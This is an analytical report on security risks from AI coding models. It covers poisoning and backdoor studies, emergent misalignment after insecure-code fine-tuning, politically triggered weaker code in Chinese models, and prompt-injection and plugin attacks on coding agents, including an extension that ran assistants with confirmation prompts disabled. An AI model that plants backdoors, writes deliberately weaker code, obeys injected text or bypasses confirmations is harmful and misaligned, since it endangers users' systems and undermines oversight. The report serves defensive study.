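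*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls that helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. The answers in the two insecure sets were identical, so the vulnerabilities alone cannot have caused the effect, and it also mattered whether the user had wanted them.

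The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers picked after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved in general, and it is still far from zero. The effect may be stronger in more capable models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

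### Two explanations

Giordani argues that training on the insecure code wore away the model's earlier training in good behaviour and let older tendencies return. As evidence, Giordani measured the probability that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B assigned to an answer in which the model wishes it could kill people. The instruction-tuned version assigned it a low probability. The base version and the instruction-tuned version further trained on insecure code assigned it much higher probabilities, which were very similar to each other.

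Giordani also compared gradients, the directions in which each training example would push the model's parameters. When the same insecure code appeared with and without an innocent reason, the two sets of gradients were often unrelated or opposed. But Giordani first subtracted the average gradient, which tends to make any two distinct groups look opposed. The comparison shows that the stated reason affects what the model learns, and is weaker evidence that the two sets push the model in opposite directions.

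Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offer a different explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. An unpleasant character would give insecure answers without warning, so training on such answers strengthens that character and brings out the rest of its behaviour. To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate components. One component was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

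They also ran an experiment that counts against the erosion of safety training as a full explanation. They took a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and trained it on bad answers. Before this, it was mostly well behaved apart from a few narrow problems. If the effect came only from losing safety training, this version should not have changed much, but it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the normal version. The two accounts are still compatible, because the version without safety training had learned to be helpful, and that could have eroded.

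### How much bad data it takes

Betley and colleagues used only insecure answers, while Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of good and bad answers, always with 6,000 examples in total. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code answers were insecure, but 25% was enough with subtly wrong health advice. To get this effect with code, an attacker would have needed up to 4,500 insecure answers in that set, compared with the 81 that gave Hossen and colleagues a working backdoor. Wang and colleagues warn that their figures are not a lower limit. The component linked to dubious characters was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the model still passed their behavioural tests at that level.

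The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They tuned one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared how the two completed 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

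Only two of the 12 models showed a significant difference in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed a significant difference in one run. But Wang and colleagues cite another team's work in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, so size is not a firm requirement. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), that team trained its models on data such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, so smaller models may just react less to code.

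Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of their models during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before its other behaviour had measurably changed. They conclude that developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping early. That helps when the training data has a harmless purpose, but if the data is poisoned, stopping early would leave a model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves well, which is harder to notice.

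The broader effect seems easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues gave their misaligned GPT-4o about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure examples did.

Later work suggests that such repairs may be incomplete. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in good data, or training on harmless data afterwards, can hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original training data. For a model trained on insecure code, those prompts are requests for code, which make up most of what a coding assistant receives.

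## Could this happen to a deployed model, and would anyone know?

Hossen and colleagues controlled all of a small training set. An attacker targeting a commercial model would have to get examples into someone else's far larger dataset. Earlier research on pretraining attacks measured the poison as a percentage of the data, which suggested that size would protect large models. Even 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

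In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attacks they tested did not require poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, so the larger models also saw more clean text. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

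The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low for ordinary prose and very high for random text. The output was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 at every model size.

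Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest. The poisoning rate therefore fell more than twentyfold while the result stayed about the same.

Another set of experiments used less compute and tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The team resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI's Pythia family (unrelated to the code completer of the same name) and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Each example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step. The team guesses that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

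The fine-tuning experiments are closer to instruction tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The team found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard tests barely changed.

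The formula for the share of bad examples, $m_c/(m_c+n_c)$, may explain this result. Let $c$ be requests that contain the trigger. Clean text almost never contains it, so $n_c$ stays close to zero however much clean text the developer adds. The same reasoning suggests that the result, which Souly and colleagues tested only for backdoors, should not carry over to triggerless poisoning. A larger dataset holds more good answers to ordinary requests, so an attacker would need more bad ones to reach the same share.

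Gibberish and a change of language are very simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated ones, such as an agent acting maliciously in a particular situation, need more poisoned examples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, compared with 80 billion for Qwen3-Coder-Next, and they did not put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic instruction tuning and safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and they describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive. They say they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

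The attacks on code models by Hossen and colleagues and by Aghakhani and colleagues each worked with fewer than 200 poisoned examples. A few hundred might therefore be enough to plant a code backdoor through a much larger tuning set, but none of the three teams tested that.

### Who could put them there

An outsider can change some of the text that developers collect for pretraining. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. This share is more than a thousand times what was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

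The estimate is an upper limit and is three years old. A change to a web page also may not reach a model, because developers filter the data they collect and some, like the Qwen Team, have another model rewrite it. Rewriting would probably destroy many triggers that depend on an exact string, though perhaps not those based on a theme.

Much less is known about instruction data. Developers often buy it from outside contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate one, but Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to alter the public web. An attacker could also plant examples in public commits or shared collections. If a few hundred examples are enough, getting them into the data is the hard part of the attack, and an outsider's chances depend on checks that developers rarely describe in detail.

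Souly and colleagues report no confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a code model in commercial use, and neither does CrowdStrike, a security company whose study of a deployed model is discussed below. The lack of a known case is some evidence against crude attacks on popular products. If an assistant had been adding conspicuous harmful code to everyday answers, as the models of Hossen and colleagues did, some of its many users would probably have noticed and reported it.

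The absence of reported cases is much weaker evidence against a careful attack than against a crude one. A backdoor with a rare trigger might never activate while anyone was looking for it, and a modest increase in common flaws would be hard to distinguish from the flaws that models write anyway. A company that found poisoned data might also fix the problem without announcing it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

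CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model in January 2025.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. They combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing text that a product places before a user's request. Most versions named a customer, a place or both, such as a financial institution or a company based in Taiwan, but these details were irrelevant to the task. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They used the downloaded model, so any effect had to come from its parameters and not from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

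With no added context, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

That is the only such rate CrowdStrike gives for a politically sensitive prompt. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked an especially bad result, and some arithmetic supports this. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate of 19%. If all 121 versions had a true rate of 19% and the answers were independent, the highest observed rate would still be around 25% by chance.

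The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong (a banned religious movement), Uyghurs and Tibet made the code less secure, and that the difference was statistically significant. This is better evidence because each term could appear in several versions of the prompt, but without the rates it is impossible to say how large the effect was.

Another language model graded the answers. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its mistakes should mostly cancel out if they were equally common with and without the political terms.

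Two other observations make a political effect more believable. In a follow-up, the researchers used several of the sensitive terms in a prompt for a complete web app. The app had a sign-up form and an admin panel, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every repetition had severe flaws (CrowdStrike does not say how many times it repeated the test), while a similar site for a football fan club had much milder ones. Political training also clearly affected how DeepSeek-R1 handled programming requests, since it refused 45% of those that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail in its visible reasoning.

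CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training a model to follow these rules could have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. CrowdStrike suggests that the weaker code was a form of emergent misalignment.

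### Later tests of the same idea

Two companies have since reported similar effects in other Chinese models. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, reports that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The only American model tested did not show this effect.

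*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Hirundo that checked code with working exploits instead of relying on a language model's opinion. Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build one BaxBench application, a service for storing private secrets, 190 times for a US defence contractor and 190 times for a Chinese one, changing only the customer's name. Of the American contractor's apps, 70% failed, compared with 59% of the Chinese contractor's, a difference of about 21 apps (Uren, 2026, *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*). Uren points out that even the lower failure rate is too high for anyone to use the model's code without other checks.

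Hirundo then edited the model to remove its pro-government political answers, and the gap disappeared. If this result holds up, it fits the side-effect explanation, because a separately planted backdoor might have survived the edit. The evidence comes from one application, though, and Hirundo sells the editing method. The earlier findings are shifts in a rate of flaws that was already high, and they don't show that anyone intended the shift, although Luria calls them "early evidence of backdoors".

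*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning ordinary industry settings, such as hospitals, banks and nuclear plants, also makes code less secure. In 5,355 tests of seven models, static analysis flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from industry prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mentioning a customer's line of work therefore does not seem to make code less secure in general, which makes the political content a more likely cause of CrowdStrike's result.

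The comparison is rough because *SecDrift* included no political terms and DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of its prompts. The scanners also missed many vulnerabilities. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs in categories where the scanners had flagged nothing and found that 24 were vulnerable.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A model trained on clean data can still react to a cue as a backdoored model would. Chen, Sun and colleagues call such weaknesses natural backdoors in *Securing Code Understanding* (2026). They used a program to search for variable names that change a model's output, a technique security researchers developed to find planted triggers. The models they tested were not known to have been poisoned.

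It found some in every model. In three models that judged whether code was defective, renaming a variable reversed the verdict between 3% and 74% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the original verdict was "defective" or "sound". The effect was smaller in two models that wrote short descriptions of code, averaging 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder, both in versions with about a billion parameters. In one example, the new name led StarCoder to describe a function that closes something as one that opens it.

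Chen and colleagues trace some of these weaknesses to accidents in the data. If a name happens to appear mostly in sound code, a model may learn to treat it as a sign that code is sound. Planted backdoors in the defect-judging models were stronger, with success rates near 100%. They were also easier to see inside the model, because inputs with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while those with a natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary inputs.

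All of these models are small or old by current standards, and none had to write a whole program from a request, so we can infer little from the study about how often current assistants have such weaknesses. The study does show that finding a trigger in a model does not prove that anybody put it there.

### Why outputs cannot reveal intent

At least four different histories could lead to a model that writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet. The developer might have trained it to do so, or an outsider might have poisoned the data. The behaviour might be a side effect of political training, or come from a chance pattern in text that nobody tampered with. Testers see only how often bad code follows each kind of prompt. Bayes' rule gives the effect of that evidence on the odds that someone did it deliberately:

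$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{outputs})}{P(\text{accidental} \mid \text{outputs})} = \frac{P(\text{outputs} \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(\text{outputs} \mid \text{accidental})} \times \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{accidental})}$$

If both explanations predict the same outputs, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Running 300,000 prompts instead of 30,000 would measure the rate more precisely, but the odds would still stay the same. Whether people suspect sabotage or a side effect will still depend on how much they already distrusted DeepSeek.

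If a model always inserted the same unusual flaw, or code that contacted one particular server, it would be hard to believe this was an accident. CrowdStrike found nothing so specific, only more of the ordinary mistakes, such as passwords written into the code and missing login checks. These mistakes don't rule out sabotage, because a careful saboteur would also choose ones that are easy to deny.

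Better evidence would have to come from the model's training examples, records of who supplied them, and the developer's instructions to its staff. Tools that scan a model's parameters may help find hidden behaviour, but what they find could be either a natural weakness or a planted one.

### Building on models whose history is unknown

Many companies now build on models whose training records they have never seen. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for the news site The Record, that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models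 for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The chairs found that such models appeal to both start-ups and large corporations because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The company estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

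Airbnb and DoorDash had neither signed a contract with a Chinese developer nor paid one. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how common the use of Chinese models is, and a company with no contract has no obvious way to demand information about the training data. Running the model on American servers keeps users' data away from its developer but doesn't change behaviour the model learned in training.

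Three companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole economy, and the chairs are arguing for an American alternative. The chairs also focus on China, but the problem is wider. Customers of a closed American model usually cannot see its training data either, and they cannot download its parameters to test them.

Open-weight models add another difficulty because anyone who downloads one can change it and pass it on. In their joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China warn that a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A business that buys one of those products may not know which model it is using or who trained it.

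## What changes when one model is built into many products?

Two products can get the same answer from the same model, with very different results. Suppose a user asks for a command to delete old log files, and the model gets the folder wrong, so the command would delete the whole project. In an autocomplete tool, nothing happens unless the programmer accepts the line and runs it, and the programmer may notice the mistake. An agent can run the command itself, and the project is deleted unless the product asks first and the user reads the request carefully. A data-analysis application may run the command on a server, where the user never sees it. If the application gives each session its own isolated copy of the files, the user just gets an error message, but if it runs generated code under an account that can change the company's live data, other customers may lose their work as well.

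For damage that happens when the code runs, a rough formula separates the model's part from the product's:

$$\text{expected harm per request} = p \times r \times h$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model's output is harmful, $r$ is the probability that a person or a program then runs it, and $h$ is the average damage when that happens. Testing a model on its own measures only $p$. The other two depend mostly on the product. Human review lowers $r$, but a programmer who catches half of the harmful suggestions only halves the expected harm. Permissions can matter far more, because $h$ can range from zero to the loss of every file the user can open.

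The order can reverse for flaws that do their damage later. Code open to SQL injection is harmless in a script that one analyst runs once on a private copy of the data, but the same lines may stay exploitable for years if a programmer accepts them into a public website.

### Invented package names

A fault in a model can reach every product built on it. One well-measured fault is that models sometimes write code that needs a package that does not exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The missing package usually causes an error, but almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker could publish harmful code under a name that a model tends to invent.

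In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. The models invented 205,474 different names. The team then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In these reruns, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. A name that recurs for one user will probably recur for others who use the same model, even in a different product.

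The models in that study are now old. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025) found that the rate of invented packages varied with the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the request was. Models with better HumanEval scores also tended to invent fewer packages. Current models are much better at coding than those of 2024, so the older percentages are probably too high for them. A lower average is only partly reassuring, because an attacker needs just one invented name that recurs.

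The risk from invented package names also depends on the product. A programmer using autocomplete has to install the package separately and may notice an unfamiliar name then. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* points out that agents can install packages themselves with little human oversight. It focuses on add-ons that influence which packages Claude Code installs, which can let in a bad package even if the model never invents a name.

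### Several assistants with the same flaw

Products can share a code editor as well as a model, because many assistants run inside the same few editors or modified versions of them. The security researcher Ari Marzouk examined such products for six months and reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-Powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster*. Marzouk traced them to the editor layer the assistants share.

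In 2026 three security companies each reported a type of flaw that affected several assistants at once. Wiz described the first in *GhostApproval*, and AIR, also known as Air Security, described the second in *Plugin4Shell*. Gal Weizman of Forever Security found the third, a group of flaws in built-in web browsers, which Spcnet.it reported in *EMBRACE* (2026).

| | GhostApproval | Plugin4Shell | EMBRACE |
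|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 8 July 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
| Finder | Wiz | AIR | Forever Security |
| Products with a fix | Amazon Q Developer, Cursor, Google Antigravity | Claude Code, OpenAI Codex | Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Desktop |
| Products without a fix when last reported | Augment, Windsurf | GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI | OpenAI Codex, VS Code |
| Disputed | Claude Code | | |

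GhostApproval allowed a malicious repository to make an assistant change files outside the user's open project. Amazon, Google and Cursor released fixes about 12 to 14 weeks after Wiz told them about the flaw. Augment acknowledged the report in February and Windsurf in June, but Wiz had heard nothing more from either company when it published. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*.

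Anthropic rejected the report in February, arguing that the user had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the change. Wiz replies that approval means little if the prompt does not show which file will change. Later versions of Claude Code warn the user. Anthropic told Wiz in July that this warning had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report. This appears to conflict with Wiz's table, which lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code.

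The September flaw concerned plugins, which are add-ons that give an agent new tools or instructions. A marketplace can lock a plugin to the exact version that was reviewed, but the flaw let whoever controlled the plugin's repository deliver different code without any action by the user. AIR told all four vendors in June, and Anthropic fixed Claude Code that month. AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August, according to the timeline in Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026). Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. When Digital Matters checked the vendors' pages on 27 September, it found no sign of a fix for GitHub Copilot. It also found that Anthropic's release notes for the repaired version did not mention the flaw, so customers who relied on those notes had no reason to update quickly.

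The October flaws were in the browsers that assistants use to preview web applications and read documentation. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) explains that the vendors had given these browsers abilities that an ordinary browser would never allow a web page. Zorz (2026) reports in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that in VS Code and Codex, one file could read everything on a developer's disk, and that both products were still unpatched on the day of publication.

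All three companies sell protection for AI tools and benefit when such flaws sound serious. AIR, for example, calls its discovery "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". The vendors' own fixes are better evidence that the problems were real.

Switching to a different model would not have removed either of the disclosed flaws. AIR describes the one it reported as a single design error that every affected vendor made, and Wiz found variations of the same mistake in six products. The vendors also had to write separate fixes, so some users were protected months before others.

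### An agent can usually do whatever its user can do

An operating system bases a program's permissions largely on which user account started it. An agent that a developer starts can therefore normally read the developer's files, use any passwords and keys stored there, and connect to the same internal systems. An ordinary program, such as a text editor, gets the same permissions, but its code determines how it uses them, while an agent's actions also depend on the text its model reads and writes.

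The agent's add-ons then inherit its permissions. AIR notes that a malicious plugin starts with access to everything the employee can reach, so it has no further barrier to break through. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, argues that companies should treat an agent as untrusted code that an adversary may be able to steer, rather than as a trusted colleague.

An autocomplete extension runs under the developer's account, but the model's output does not use those permissions until someone accepts and runs it. An application on a server runs with the server account's permissions, not the user's. If that account can read every customer's records, a mistake there could do more damage than one on a developer's laptop.

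Attackers have already used these permissions. HEAL Security reports that attackers took over the GitHub repository of Trivy, a security scanner, and published a tampered editor extension. The extension used the developer's own AI assistants, rather than conventional spyware, to search the machine. It started any of five assistants that were installed, including Claude, Codex and GitHub Copilot, with their usual requests for confirmation turned off.

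The instruction came from a program already running under the developer's account, and the assistants had permission to search, so the attackers did not need a poisoned or even a flawed model. Choosing a less popular assistant would have helped only if it was not one of the five.

### Why data can act as an instruction

When an agent opens a file, the program around the model adds the file's contents to the same sequence of tokens that holds the vendor's text and the user's request. If $s$ is the vendor's text, $u$ is the request and $d$ is the material from the file, the model calculates

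$$P(o_t \mid s, u, d, o_{<t})$$

for each token of its answer. Products insert markers between the parts, and developers train models to give more weight to some parts than to others. But this training only makes it more likely that the model will treat $d$ as mere information. The model cannot simply ignore $d$, since a summary of a file has to depend on what is in the file. Prompt injection exploits this by putting text in $d$ that the model follows as if it came from the user.

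Databases once had a similar problem. SQL injection works when a program joins a command and a visitor's input into one piece of text, and programmers can prevent it by sending the two separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. Current language models don't separate instructions from other text as strictly. Google fixed the flaw that the security company Aikido had found in Gemini CLI, but CyberScoop reports that Aikido's Rein Daelman said the cause lies in the basic design of most AI models and that Gemini was "not an isolated case".

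Elad Meged of Novee Security stole secrets from the code repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by attacking the companies' own agents in their default configurations, according to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. He presented the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In the Anthropic case, the injected text arrived in a GitHub issue, where people report bugs, and the attack ended with stolen credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic released several patches in response. It also warns that other organisations could be exposed in the same way, because the vendors shipped similar default settings to their customers.

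An agent used to look for security flaws has the same problem, because it has to read the untrusted code. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration attack on Claude Code and Codex while they are doing this job. The institute built the attack for agents running on any of three Anthropic models or on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the weakness was not limited to one model.

A skill is a file of instructions that a user installs for the agent to follow, so the agent has a good reason to obey whatever is inside. In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files on two agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. These rates apply once a malicious skill is in place, and do not measure how often users install one.

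The day after Yang and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere published a common format for packaging skills and other add-ons. A malicious plugin in that format could work unchanged in several companies' agents. The format should also make it easier to write one scanner that checks plugins for all of these agents.

### Does relying on a few models make failures correlated?

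When many products depend on a few models, a common worry is that they will fail together instead of one at a time. This would not change the average number of failures. Suppose that each of $n$ products has a probability $p$ of a serious failure in a given year, and that the failures of any two products have a correlation of $\rho$. The number of products that fail, $X$, then has the following mean and variance:

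$$E[X] = np \qquad \operatorname{Var}(X) = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

If each of 100 products has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the average is one failure a year for any value of $\rho$. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more products fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If the products always fail together, that chance is 1%, and all 100 fail at once. Losing all 100 in one year is worse than having 100 failures spread over a century, because customers have no working product to switch to and a limited number of experts must help everyone at the same time.

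Real products lie somewhere between these extremes, and there is only indirect evidence of where. Some of it suggests that even models from different companies fail in similar ways. All five models that Sun and colleagues tested wrote less secure code in insecure surroundings. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used general test questions rather than coding tasks, but its results suggest that ten vendors provide much less protection than ten independent sources would.

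Other failures differ a lot between models. One of the poisoning attacks that Hossen and colleagues adapted usually worked on CodeLlama but hardly ever on DeepSeek-Coder. A backdoor planted in one company's training data would not normally be in an unrelated model unless both companies had collected the same poisoned examples. Using several models therefore probably protects better against a planted backdoor than against the ordinary mistakes that most models make. It does little about a design error that several product teams have made separately.

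Relying on a few suppliers also means that one repair can reach everybody. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can replace the model there, and every product that uses it through that service can get the new version without its users installing anything. Product updates can also install automatically, as Amazon's fix for GhostApproval did unless a customer's network blocked it. If a hundred companies had each trained their own model, each would have to find and repair its own faults, and many would have fewer security staff than the largest developers.

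This argument is strongest for models that a developer hosts and maintains. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model do not update automatically, and replacing one can be slow, as DoorDash's estimate suggests. A supplier may also decide not to repair a product, as Google did with Gemini CLI. The same update system can also deliver a new fault to every customer on the same day.

Repairing a model does not fix the code it has already written. If the model has omitted a security check for a year, the affected programs stay vulnerable until their owners find and fix them one by one.

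## Why are the security effects still poorly understood?

Nobody knows how many programs in use contain flaws written by a code model, or how many of those flaws stem from its training data. Model developers publish little about that data. Most experiments use models and tasks unlike those in the products people work with, and the products change before the results appear. Once software is released, it is hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote a vulnerable line, and vulnerability reporting systems have no standard way to record a fault in a model itself.

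### What developers disclose about training data

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

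The number of summaries has grown quickly. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five in January 2026. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had 80 on its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral's Devstral 2, a coding model.

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. Small developers, such as the French company Pleias, got most of the best grades.

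These grades measure how well a summary helps copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Even an A+ summary might be of little use to someone looking for poisoned examples. The template sorts data by source (public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data), and the Act calls for broad coverage more than technical detail. A developer could therefore complete the template correctly without showing any instruction pairs or naming the people who wrote them.

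In practice the summaries are vaguer than that. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reports that most developers name Common Crawl as a source but not which version they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled. Answers about synthetic data are often ambiguous too. The version matters for security because some developers, like the Qwen Team, have a model write question-and-answer pairs from Common Crawl pages. If investigators learned that someone had planted text on certain web pages in March, they would need to know which crawl a developer used to tell whether that text could have reached the model.

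System cards and model cards, which developers publish alongside a model, do not fill the gap. Open Future reports in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 describe the training data only very briefly. Maynard, who compares the EU summaries on a personal website, describes the usual disclosure as a paragraph about a mix of public information, licensed data and data from the developer's own teams. A reader cannot tell from this whether the instruction pairs came from contractors, public commits or another model, and a different set of people could tamper with each source.

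Companies that build a model into their own products are entitled to more information about it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must give these companies technical documentation and keep it available for the authorities. But open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the EU classes them as posing systemic risk, so a company that downloads a model for free may get less information about it.

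Even a complete list of the coding examples might not be enough. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI and code security, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) also tuned two open-weight models on online comments that contained no code. The rate of problems in the models' Python code rose by 16% in relative terms after training on harmless comments, and by 34% after training on toxic ones. The models passed at least as many functional tests as before. This suggests that data unrelated to programming can change the code a model writes, but it is weak evidence about security. The programs were answers to HumanEval exercises, which offer few chances to write a vulnerability, and one of the two checking tools looks mainly for general coding faults.

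### Small experiments and large products

Wu and colleagues reviewed 149 papers on writing code, finding bugs and translating programs between languages, and found that researchers rely heavily on short Python exercises. Of the 15 code-writing benchmarks they list, nine cover only Python and none is a security benchmark. Datasets for finding vulnerabilities focus more on C and C++, and cover only some of the more than 940 types of flaw in MITRE's catalogue. Researchers have therefore done much of their testing of flaw-finding tools on languages that most code-writing benchmarks leave out.

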